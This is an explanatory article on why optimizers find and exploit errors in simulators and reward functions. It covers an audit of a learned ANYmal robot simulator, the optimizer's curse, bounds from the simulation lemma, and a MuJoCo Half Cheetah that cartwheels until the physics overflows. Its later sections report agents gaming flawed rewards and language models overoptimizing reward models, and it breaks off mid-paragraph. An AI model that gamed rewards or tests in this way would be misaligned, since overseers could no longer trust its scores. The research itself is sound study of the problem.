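A simulator with an average error of 0.01 can still have an error of 1 on one step in a hundred. An evaluation environment is sound over every policy that can reach *S* only if its large errors are harmless wherever they occur, and the average error is almost no help in checking that.

In Singh's data, the worst 5% of the 3,200 overlapping stretches carried 92.6% of the total error, and those stretches all came from two short passages of the recording. The published ANYmal simulator did worse than a forecast of no change under one of four reasonable ways of averaging the errors, but not under the other three.

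The same thing happens when researchers compare success rates. *ProWorld* (2026) ran fixed policies inside a learned simulator whose training data included failures. Across 12 pairings of a policy with a task, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.95, which is strong evidence that the simulator can rank policies like those tested. However, the fitted line still gives a policy that always fails in reality a simulated success rate of about 10%, or about 18% when the simulator was trained without failure data. *WorldFailBench* (2026) checked whether simulators that match real success rates also reproduce the failures. Some were wrong about which failures occurred or when, and they often understated how much a change in the scene affected success.

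### The audit of the ANYmal simulator

Singh's audit, the source of several of these numbers, shows what happens when an optimizer trains a policy in a simulator that has passed ordinary checks. Li, Krause and Hutter published this learned simulator, the Robotic World Model, in 2025 for the four-legged ANYmal D robot. One neural network predicts the next state from the last 32 states and joint commands, and a second predicts foot contacts and whether the robot has fallen. A policy then trains on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of simulated walking.

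Singh, an independent researcher working on a 2017 laptop, rebuilt the model and confirmed before any training that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the published code. Singh's training data, which had been released with the code, came from a conventional simulator and consisted of ten 20-second episodes of trotting on flat ground, with no falls and about twenty speed commands.

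Singh used MuJoCo to build the physics model that stood in for reality, tuned it on the recording and froze its settings before training any policy. The original authors' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model.

In a pilot, a policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of physics episodes, while policies from three of Singh's rebuilt simulators fell in every episode. Yet those three had simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for the policy from the released simulator. A designer who saw only the simulated returns would have preferred the three policies that always fell. Part of the gap in returns may exist only because the released simulator subtracts a penalty from the reward and the rebuilt ones did not.

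The rebuilt simulators almost never predicted a fall, and the policies trained in them strayed at least 6.6 times as far from the recorded data as the authors' policy did. The policy trained in the released simulator strayed only 1.9 times as far. A test on held-out recordings could not have revealed the problem, because those recordings showed the same flawless gait.

#### Whether the simulator's own uncertainty can warn of errors

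The penalty in the released simulator is meant to address this problem. Five predictors forecast each step, and training subtracts their disagreement from the reward. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined how well this disagreement tracks the real error.

The disagreement ranked the errors well but badly understated their size. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the error was +0.90, where +1 would mean that the two put every case in the same order. If the disagreement were a well-calibrated standard deviation, about 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. To reach 68%, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large one step ahead, 31 times as large at 100 steps and 42 times as large at 368. A designer could correct for a constant factor by raising the weight of the penalty, but no single weight can correct for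 one that grows along the rollout.

Singh found several causes. Each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also feeds all five the average of their predictions at each step, which stops their differences from building up. Letting each predictor continue from its own forecasts raised the 4.6% to 33%. Even one step ahead, before anything could build up, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied.

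Each predictor also estimates its own uncertainty σ, but the training loss makes that estimate useless. The loss is the squared error of a random sample from the prediction. Its expected value is (μ − y)² + σ², where μ is the predicted value and y the true one, so it is smallest when σ is zero, whatever the data.

Singh trained no policies in that study, so it doesn't measure how much the poor scale hurts a policy's performance. The audit gives some indication. Singh used the same recording to rebuild the simulator with five predictors and the penalty, then trained two policies in it. One stood still and the other fell in every episode.

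Singh then generated 6 million steps of much more varied data in the physics model, including falls and random motion, and trained new simulators on them. In one of these, the policy learned to end its imagined episodes immediately, shortening them from 228 steps to 1, because the disagreement penalty outweighed any reward it could get by walking. Singh partly blames two mistakes of his own, a poor choice of scale for the state values and too little training.

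#### More accurate copies, worse policies

Ordinary accuracy checks did not identify the good simulators. A new simulator, given twice as much training on the 6 million steps, predicted the physics model better than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the authors' trusted policy in the new simulator, it fell in 39% of imagined episodes, while it never fell in the released one.

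Testing one step ahead was misleading even for comparing training methods. Such networks are commonly trained to predict each step from the true previous state. Compared with training on the network's own 8-step rollouts, this made the error about 10% smaller one step ahead, but twice as large at 100 steps and five times as large at 368. A network trained only from true states isn't trained to recover from its own errors.

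In the last experiment, Singh started from the released simulator, which did produce walking policies, and fine-tuned it in small steps on data from the physics model. Singh then trained two or three policies in each of 18 copies saved along the way. A walking score measured how well a policy followed its speed commands without falling. The authors' policy scored 0.94, standing still scored 0.07, and the two policies from the unchanged simulator scored 0.61 and 0.57. A copy failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15.

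| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 0 |

All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the original did at both 1 and 8 steps, but 13 of them failed. A designer who picked the three copies with the lowest error at 1 step, or at 8, would have picked three that failed. At 100 steps, only two copies predicted the physics model better than the original did.

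Singh then ranked the 19 simulators, the original and its copies, by several checks and compared each ranking with the walking scores. Error at 8 steps had a rank correlation of about −0.4 with those scores, so it put the simulators partly in reverse order. The best check was to run the authors' trusted policy inside each simulator. The rank correlation with the walking scores was +0.84 for disagreement among the predictors during that run and +0.79 for the policy's success in following its speed commands.

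Singh doesn't know why the more accurate copies gave worse policies. Fine-tuning may have made the five predictors disagree more, so that the penalty made walking harder to learn, but nobody has tested this. If so, the copies failed partly because of the penalty, and their failure is weaker evidence of errors in the predicted motion.

The good result for the trusted policy is also tentative. It comes from secondary tests, and the primary tests, whose rules Singh had fixed in advance, were inconclusive. For example, error at 100 steps had a rank correlation of +0.16 with walking (95% interval −0.34 to +0.65). All 19 simulators descend from one released model, and the check may only measure how far each copy has moved from the simulator in which the trusted policy learned to walk.

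The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and the policies were evaluated in Singh's own physics model. No policy ran on hardware. Training was short, and even the policies from the unchanged simulator fell in 31% and 35% of the walking-score episodes. A team building its first simulator for a new robot may also have no trusted policy to run.

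## Why does the optimizer end up at the errors?

A flaw that turns up once in ten million steps would do little harm at that rate, but optimization makes policies meet it more often than testers do. Choosing the highest-scoring of many policies favours those whose scores are higher than they should be. Once a policy has learned to reach a flaw that raises its score, it can also return to it on every run and stay there.

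### Keeping the highest score

Suppose an optimizer compares *N* policies that would all earn the same return in reality, and the simulator scores each of them slightly wrongly. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. For a policy picked in advance, the simulated score is right on average. But the optimizer keeps the policy with the highest score, and because all the policies are equally good, that is the one with the largest error.

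The expected largest error grows with the number of policies, *N*. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 policies. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives about 3.9 for 10,000 policies and 4.9 for a million. If the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 5 points of return, the winner among a million equally good policies will look, on average, about 24 points better than it is.

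Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several projects and the company picks the one with the highest estimate. The company should expect that project to be worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest one creates a bias.

The optimizer's curse requires only that the errors differ between policies and that the optimizer can't detect them. The errors don't have to change from run to run, and a flawed simulator will usually give the same policy the same wrong score every time. This matters when rechecking the winning policy. Fresh runs in the same simulator will lower a score that was high because of a few lucky test runs, but they will reproduce one that was high because of a simulator flaw.

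Real policies are not equally good, and this weakens the curse. Smith and Winkler worked through a case with three options whose true values are equally spaced. The article's figures for this case were wrong, and their 2007 correction gives the right ones. All figures are in standard deviations of the error.

| Distance between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
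|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A similar calculation shows how much of a winner's lead is real. Suppose that true returns vary between policies with standard deviation τ, that simulator errors vary with standard deviation σ, and that both follow normal distributions. On average, error then accounts for this share of any policy's lead over the average score:

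$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

With τ = 10 and σ = 5, the share due to error is 20%. The best of 10,000 policies would score about 43 points above the average, with about 34 of those points real and 9 due to error.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking every estimate toward what one expected beforehand, and shrinking less reliable estimates more. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the method for general readers, and several commenters there objected that the corrected figures still depend on assumptions about the options and the size of the errors. This objection matters for simulators because a designer has to know how large the errors are for the kind of policy the optimizer produces, and the usual tests measure errors for other kinds of policy.

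The calculation could overstate the largest error because an optimizer's candidates are usually variations on one another. They share many of their errors, so a million of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws. The calculation could also understate the largest error because a normal distribution makes very large errors practically impossible. The largest of a billion draws is expected to be only about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, but simulator errors don't have to follow a normal distribution. If an error like the one that threw the can out of its basket raised the score, it could outweigh every real difference between policies.

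### Training on many simulators at once

Robot builders often train a policy on many versions of a simulator, each with slightly different masses, friction or delays. In *Assessing Transferability in Reinforcement Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters analyse the selection effect in that setting. They call it the *simulation optimization bias* and use an estimate based on it to decide when training can stop.

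Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that define a policy, and ξ for the physical parameters of one version of the simulator. The designer would like to maximize the average return over all plausible versions, *J*(θ), but can only compute the average over *n* versions drawn at random:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big], \qquad \hat J_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

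For a policy fixed before the draw, the sample average is right on average, so 𝔼[*Ĵ*ₙ(θ)] = *J*(θ). Training, however, chooses the policy after the draw. Whatever versions come up, the best score on them is at least as high as the score of any particular policy θ:

$$\max_{\theta'}\hat J_n(\theta')\;\ge\;\hat J_n(\theta)$$

Taking the average over all possible draws on both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta'}\hat J_n(\theta')\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_n(\theta)\big]=J(\theta)$$

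This holds for every θ, including the one that is truly best. The bias is therefore never negative:

$$\text{bias}_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_{\theta}J(\theta)\;\ge\;0$$

When an optimizer picks the design with the best average score on a sample of simulated conditions, that score is, in expectation, at least as high as the best average any design can achieve across all conditions. For example, suppose that half of all floors are slippery. One gait earns 10 points on slippery floors and nothing on the others, and a second gait does the reverse, so each averages 5 points across all floors. A designer who trains on a single sampled floor always finds a gait that scores 10, which overestimates its true average by 5 points. The expected best score is about 6.9 with four sampled floors, 5.7 with 30, and 5.4 with 100.

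*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* proves that sampling more versions of the simulator never increases the expected bias. A policy's average score over *n* + 1 versions equals the average of the *n* + 1 smaller averages that each leave out one version. Choosing the best policy separately for each smaller average would score at least as well as using one policy for all of them. The expected best score on *n* + 1 versions therefore can't exceed the expected best score on *n*, so the expected bias can't grow either.

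The longer paper illustrates the bias with a person sitting in a catapult that is about to fire straight up, on either Mars or Venus. The planets differ in gravity, and the catapults differ in spring stiffness and how far the spring is already stretched. The person doesn't know which planet it is and can only set the spring, trying to keep the average peak height as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, the bias is about 0.91 metres, meaning the best shot on the sample looks that much lower than the best shot really is. The person's disappointment is at least as large, because a setting chosen from the sample can't do better in reality than the best setting. When the researchers imitated an imperfect optimizer by adding random error to the chosen setting, its shot went about 4.23 metres higher than the best possible one, a larger loss than the bias.

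#### Errors that all the simulators share

More samples remove only the errors that differ from one version to the next. The return in version *i* has three parts:

$$J(\theta,\xi_i)=J_{\text{real}}(\theta)+g(\theta)+u_i(\theta)$$

Here *uᵢ* is the error specific to version *i* and *g* is the error common to all versions. Averaging over *n* independent versions shrinks the typical size of the *u* term roughly as 1/√*n*, but *g* stays the same. With very many versions, the optimizer maximizes *J*_real + *g*. If the physics engine lets a 10-kilogram ramp slide through a wall, it will probably let a 12-kilogram one through too, and a thousand versions with different ramps will all contain the flaw.

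Muratore and colleagues trained policies to balance a ball on a plate in one physics engine, Vortex, and tested them in another, Bullet, after matching the two as closely as they could. The learned policies did worse in Bullet, though the drop was smaller for those trained on randomized versions of Vortex. A classical controller, computed from the equations of motion without any simulated trials, did well in both engines.

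In the longer paper, policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation but mostly failed on real machines. They failed in 38 of 40 trials on a ball-balancing plate and in all 10 on a cart that has to keep a pole upright. Most policies trained on many versions of the simulator worked on both machines. But every policy had a larger gap between simulation and reality on the cart than on the plate. The researchers suspect the cause is the badly worn plastic gear that drives the cart. No version of the simulator included this wear.

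*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for policies that train entirely inside a learned simulator, using a method that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. If the noise in the predicted rewards averages zero, the policy's updates still point in the right direction on average, and the extra variation from the noise shrinks with more rollouts. An error that gives too much reward in the same situation every time doesn't average out, and more rollouts only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise.

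### How visits multiply an error

Selection explains why the winning policy's score is too high. The size of the overestimate depends on how much time the policy spends where the simulator is wrong.

The return can be written in a form that makes this visible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) expresses it as reward multiplied by *discounted visit counts*. The count *F*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times a policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less:

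$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

A policy's discounted visit counts always add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Its return depends on how it distributes that total across states and actions.

To see what a simulator error does to the return, imagine running a policy in the simulator for the first *t* steps and in reality from then on. With *t* = 0 the whole run is real, and as *t* grows the whole run becomes simulated. Each time the switch moves one step later, a single real step becomes a simulated one, and the total changes by the error of that step. Adding up all the changes gives an exact formula:

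$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}(s,a)\;e^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$$e^{\pi}(s,a)=r_{\text{sim}}-r_{\text{real}}+\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{sim}}\big[V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{real}}\big[V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}(s')\big]\Big)$$

*V*(*s*′) is the return that the policy would collect in reality from the next state onward. The error *e* therefore has two parts. The simulator can give the wrong immediate reward, and it can move the robot to a better or worse next state than reality would. Jamieson gives the second part in matrix form in a University of Washington lecture.

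The visit counts in the formula come from running the policy in the simulator. Even a huge error contributes nothing if the policy never enters the state where it occurs, while a small error in a state that the policy occupies for the whole run is counted 100 times.

#### The simulation lemma

Designers rarely know the error in every state, but they may be able to put a limit on it. The *simulation lemma* turns that limit into one on the error in the return. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) uses the lemma to work out how much an agent must explore before it can trust its own model of the world. (This is Satinder Singh, not the Singh who audited the ANYmal simulator.)

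Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the simulator computes them correctly, and that it assigns at most a fraction δ of the probability to the wrong next state, whatever the current state and action. Then the lemma guarantees that

$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears squared, once because a mistake can happen at any step and once because it can spoil all the steps after it. Small one-step errors can thus grow into something a policy learns to exploit, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

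For long horizons, the bound quickly becomes useless, because it can exceed the highest possible return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the standard proof, which lets a fresh fraction δ of the probability go wrong at every step, even when more than all of it has already done so. They track how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains after *t* steps. This gives a limit that no further argument can improve without extra assumptions:

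$$\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The table gives both limits as a percentage of the highest possible return.

| Misplaced probability per step (δ) | γ = 0.9, original | γ = 0.9, tight | γ = 0.99, original | γ = 0.99, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 9% | 8.3% | 99% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 47.4% | 990% | 90.8% |

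Even under the tight limit, a simulator that assigns 99% of the probability correctly at every step can still misjudge a return by half of its maximum.

Lobel and Parr prove that the limit is tight with a two-state example. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives none and can't be left. In their version, the simulator wrongly predicts a small chance of dropping into the second state. The bound is the same if the simulator and reality are swapped. If a robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step but its simulator never predicts a fall, the simulated return is 100 and the real one is about 50. The learned ANYmal simulators erred in this direction, missing nearly all falls.

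#### One unchecked action

An error in a single unvisited place can also spread to everything that leads there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small example in which an owner decides whether to keep or replace an engine with low or high mileage. The policy under study keeps the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, but the recorded data contain no replacements at high mileage.

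The standard check on such value estimates is the Bellman equation, under which the value of a decision equals the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. The policy leads to the one combination missing from the data. Suppose the estimate for that combination is ten units too high. Solving the equations for the other three combinations then gives estimates that satisfy the check exactly on all the recorded data but are 7.36 to 9.00 units too high. Keeping the engine when its mileage is low is really worth about 5.3, but the estimate is 13.5.

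### A glitch worth 818 points

To see how selection and visits combine, suppose a simulated robot receives a reward equal to its speed at each step, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. A gait that exploits no simulator errors earns 1 per step, for a return of 1/(1−0.99) = 100.

The simulator also has a contact glitch. If the robot wedges its foot against the ground in a particular way, the engine pushes it forward at 10 times the honest speed for as long as it holds the pose. Reaching the pose takes 20 steps, which earn nothing. The simulated return is

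$$J_{\text{sim}}=0.99^{20}\times\frac{10}{1-0.99}\approx 0.818\times 1{,}000\approx 818$$

On a real machine, the same movements leave the robot stuck with a return of zero, yet the optimizer scores this policy more than eight times as high as a good one.

Suppose that recorded motion of the real robot passes through the wedged pose once in ten million steps. If the designers replay a million steps in the simulator, their chance of meeting the glitch even once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%. If they do meet it, they see one odd step in a million. Averaged over motion like the recording, the glitch adds a millionth of a point to the reward per step, far below any error they could detect or would care about.

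The exploit spends 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its discounted time in the glitch. That is roughly 8 million times the share in the recorded motion, and the error in the return grows by the same factor, from about 0.0001 to 818. The rule for clean tests multiplies 3/*n* by the largest such ratio. Even with no errors in a million recorded steps, the rule's upper limit on this policy's error rate would exceed 100%, so the test would not constrain it.

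The search also has far more chances than the testers to find the glitch. Over the 205 million steps of training in Singh's experiments, even a policy that moved exactly like the recording would run into it about 20 times. A single encounter is just an outlier in the testers' average, but in training each one gives ten times the usual reward, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely. That brings more encounters, which strengthen the same actions again.

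### Errors that raise the score and errors that lower it

Suppose the flaw instead lowers the score. When the robot passes through the same rare pose, the engine throws it backwards, and it loses 10 points for every step it spends there. The optimizer learns a policy that never enters the pose, so the flaw doesn't affect the policy's score. The normal gait earns 100 both in simulation and in reality.

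Avoiding the pose lowers the real return if the best real behaviour passes through it. Suppose a faster gait would really earn 1.5 per step, for a return of 150, but has to pass through the flaw. The optimizer will end up with the slower gait that avoids the flaw, which earns 50 points less, and the designers will probably never know that the faster one was possible. The robots that would learn to place cans too cautiously in the PhysX benchmark would lose performance in the same way.

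Lobel and Parr's argument about optimized policies separates the two costs. Let π* be the policy that is best in reality and π̂ the one that is best in the simulator. The real loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)={}&\big[J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)\big]\\&+\big[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)\big]\\&+\big[J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\big]\end{aligned}$$

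The top line is how much the simulator underrates the best policy, and the bottom line is how much it overrates the chosen one. The middle line can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest simulated score. So the loss is at most the sum of the other two lines, which is at most twice the limit from the simulation lemma. For the glitch, the three lines are 0, −718 and 818, which add up to the 100 points that the honest gait would have earned.

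Errors in the robot's favour are also worse because a team can't detect them from the chosen policy's score. With the backward-throwing flaw, the final policy's simulated return of 100 is correct, so the team gets what it expects. With the forward-pushing flaw, the team expects 818 and gets nothing.

The asymmetry has an exact form when designers restrain the optimizer by charging it for departing from a starting policy π₀. If the charge is the usual one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), the best policy under it is

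$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Here *x* is an outcome, *R* its score, and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain failure once in 10,000 tries, and all other outcomes have equal scores. If the failure's score is too high by 10β, the failure will make up about 69% of what the new policy does. If the score is too low by 10β, the failure will occur about once in 220 million tries, which is more than a hundred million times less often.

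*CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which outcomes optimization will amplify when a learned model judges robots from images. It also reports that evaluating such a judge can hide failures in the same cases that optimization then amplifies.

### When the argument fails

An optimizer doesn't always end up at a flaw, because some flaws don't yield enough reward. In the robot example, the glitch is 20 unrewarded steps away, so it beats the normal gait only if its reward is more than 1/0.818, or about 1.22 per step. At 1.2, the glitch's simulated return is 98, so the optimizer keeps the normal gait, which returns 100. At 1.25, the glitch returns 102, so the optimizer switches to it, even though it is worth nothing in reality and the normal gait is worth 100.

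The comparison also depends on how good the policy already is. A half-trained robot that earns 0.2 per step has a return of 20, and a glitch that yields 0.5 per step would raise that to 41. The robot may learn the glitch first and abandon it later if the search finds the intended gait. If the search stops trying other movements before then, the robot may never stop using the glitch.

An optimizer may ignore a flaw that takes too long to reach, because discounting reduces the value of later rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, going to the original glitch is worthwhile if the robot can reach it within 229 steps. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 21 steps. Lowering γ therefore makes the optimizer less likely to exploit distant flaws, but also less likely to pursue distant rewards that are legitimate.

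Other flaws are out of the optimizer's reach. The hide-and-seek agents could no longer run away forever once their designers had walled in the play area, and a robot whose motors can't produce the necessary torque will never wedge its foot. If a simulator leaves something out, as the driving simulator left out ambulances, the resulting failure doesn't depend on the search and would happen even with a weak optimizer or a hand-written controller.

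A search can also miss a flaw that it is able to reach. If reaching the flaw takes 20 correct choices between two options, with no reward along the way, random attempts will succeed about once in a million tries. With 40 choices, they will succeed about once in a trillion. Flaws that give a little reward at each stage are much easier to find, because a learning algorithm can improve on partial success. Luck also matters, as only one of three Q*bert runs with the same simple evolution strategy found the million-point bug.

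Selection does little harm when the real differences between options are much larger than the errors. In the engine example, the two decisions at high mileage differ in true value by 0.231. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates that random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 inflate the higher estimate by only 0.00001, while errors of 0.5 inflate it by 0.18. Selection also does little harm when a robot either walks or falls over, as long as the simulator models falling correctly.

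An inflated prediction is only weak evidence that a search has found a flaw. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners, which use a learned simulator to search for good sequences of actions before acting. Some try random sequences, and others follow the gradient, changing the actions in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. Every planner predicted a higher return than it received, by about 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30 steps ahead.

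The paper attributes the general optimism to its method of fitting value estimates, which deliberately favors high values. It finds no evidence that adding gradient search to random sampling exploits the simulator more than sampling alone, although the pure gradient planner was the most optimistic at 20 and 30 steps. A fair test for exploitation has to compare the gap for an optimized policy with that for ordinary policies in the same simulator.

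A simulator's ranking error may never lead to an exploit in practice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves, under broad conditions, that an imperfect simulator will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, but the two policies may differ by a trivial amount, or a search may never produce either of them.

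## Does a stronger optimizer exploit more?

An optimizer may be stronger because it takes more search steps, trains a larger policy network, plans further ahead, or runs with better settings. A language model agent can also use outside knowledge, such as how programmers usually write tests.

Suppose a weak optimizer can reach the policies in a set Π₁, a stronger one can reach all of those and some others, together Π₂, and each finds the highest-scoring policy within its reach. Then

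$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_2}J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_1}J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

The simulated score therefore never falls as the optimizer's reach grows, but the real return of the winning policy can rise or fall. In the wedged-foot example, a search too weak to find the glitch returns the normal gait, which earns 100 on a real machine, and a stronger search returns the exploit, which earns nothing. If the extra reach had added only a faster gait that works on a real machine, the stronger search would have done better both in simulation and on the real machine. Only experiments can show which outcome is more common.

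### Better settings break MuJoCo

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, changed only the settings of PETS, an algorithm from 2018. PETS first tries random actions in the environment and trains several neural networks on the results to predict the next state. It then repeatedly plans with those networks, carries out the plan in the environment, and retrains them on all the data so far. On Half Cheetah it ran for 300 trials of 1,000 steps, or a little over four hours of simulated running.

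To plan, PETS draws many random sequences of actions, predicts the return of each with its networks, keeps the best few, and draws new sequences close to those. After several rounds it acts, then plans again. The experiment contained two simulators, the learned networks and MuJoCo, which stood in for reality. The flaw that mattered was in MuJoCo, and the networks learned from MuJoCo's data how to reach it.

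Zhang and colleagues divided the settings into two groups. One controls how the networks train, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The other controls the planner, including how many sequences it draws and how many steps ahead it looks. For comparison they used the values that a human expert had tuned for the original algorithm. Four automatic methods then searched for better values in one group while the other group stayed at the expert's values:

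- Random search tried 40 random combinations.
- Hyperband started many combinations with few trials each and kept only the promising ones.
- Population-based training ran many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst with slightly altered copies of the best, so that settings changed during training.
- A variant with backtracking also returned a copy to an earlier checkpoint when its performance dropped.

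Automatic tuning beat the expert's settings on every task. The final return was 1.5 to 2 times as high on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and about ten times as high on Half Cheetah, where the five best members of the population averaged around 50,000 points. A run has 1,000 steps and the reward at each step is roughly the speed in metres per second, so 50,000 points means an average speed of about 50 metres per second, or 180 kilometres an hour.

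The cheetah reached that speed by cartwheeling. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a post about the same experiments, explains that a stumble can turn into a cartwheel, and that an unbroken chain of cartwheels builds up far more speed than running. Some runs went so fast that the physics engine's numbers overflowed. MuJoCo then logged a warning such as "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC at DOF 0", followed by a note that the simulation was unstable at 40.42 seconds. QACC is the engine's list of accelerations, and its first entry in Half Cheetah (DOF 0) is the body's forward acceleration. At 0.05 seconds per action, 40.42 seconds is about 808 steps into the 1,000-step run. The researchers stopped drawing a learning curve once a third of the population had crashed in this way.

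The greedier backtracking variant usually missed the cartwheel. When the planner's settings were tuned, most of its runs scored about 10,000, which is what a cheetah scores by running fast with the intended gait. Backtracking replaced any cheetah that stumbled, but a cheetah has to stumble before it learns to roll. A search that tolerated a temporary loss did find the exploit. Top scores also fell when population-based training copied a successful member's networks without the data it had collected, by 25% when the planner was tuned and by 75% when the networks were tuned.

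Longer planning had no consistent effect. On Hopper, the tuned planners looked further ahead as training went on, probably because their networks had become accurate enough to make long plans useful. On Half Cheetah, only the backtracking variant steadily changed its planning distance, by shortening it. The offline planners described earlier are better evidence that planning distance matters, because their predictions exceeded their results by more at 30 steps than at 10.

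The cartwheel is partly a loophole in the reward, which has no term for posture. The unlimited speed is a simulator flaw, since no real machine can accelerate without limit, and Zhang and colleagues call it a bug in the environment. They had no physical cheetah to show them the speed at which the simulation stops matching reality. Still, researchers had used Half Cheetah for years, and Lambert and colleagues write that the best algorithms seemed close to the limit of realistic behaviour. Those years of use with less well-tuned optimizers had given researchers little warning of what a well-tuned one would do.

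### Experiments that vary strength on purpose

The Half Cheetah study compares weaker and stronger searches, but it wasn't designed to measure exploitation. Two studies from 2022 were designed to measure it, although both used a flawed reward instead of flawed physics.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, dosing insulin, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward, then scored them on the reward the designers wanted. In five of the nine cases, the true score fell as the agent's network grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size.

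| What the researchers increased | Task | Score on the flawed reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All four | Usually rose | Fell in 5 of 9 cases |
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Accuracy of observations | Epidemic | Roughly constant | Fell slightly |

The true score fell suddenly in one traffic case, where the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. A smaller network let its cars merge from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. A larger network stopped its cars on the ramp for good. The cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, so the average speed rose, but the average journey became much longer because some passengers never arrived. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have seen the two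 scores improve together. In most of the nine cases, the flawed and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, as simulated and real scores do in a good validation study.

Stronger optimizers didn't always do worse. One Riverraid reward function rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the real game. In that task, however, some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock ran on, so the plane stayed alive without shooting. Pan and colleagues mention this only in passing and do not tie it to network size.

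Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as correct. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimized language models against these imitations in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling has the language model write *n* answers and selects the one the imitation scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

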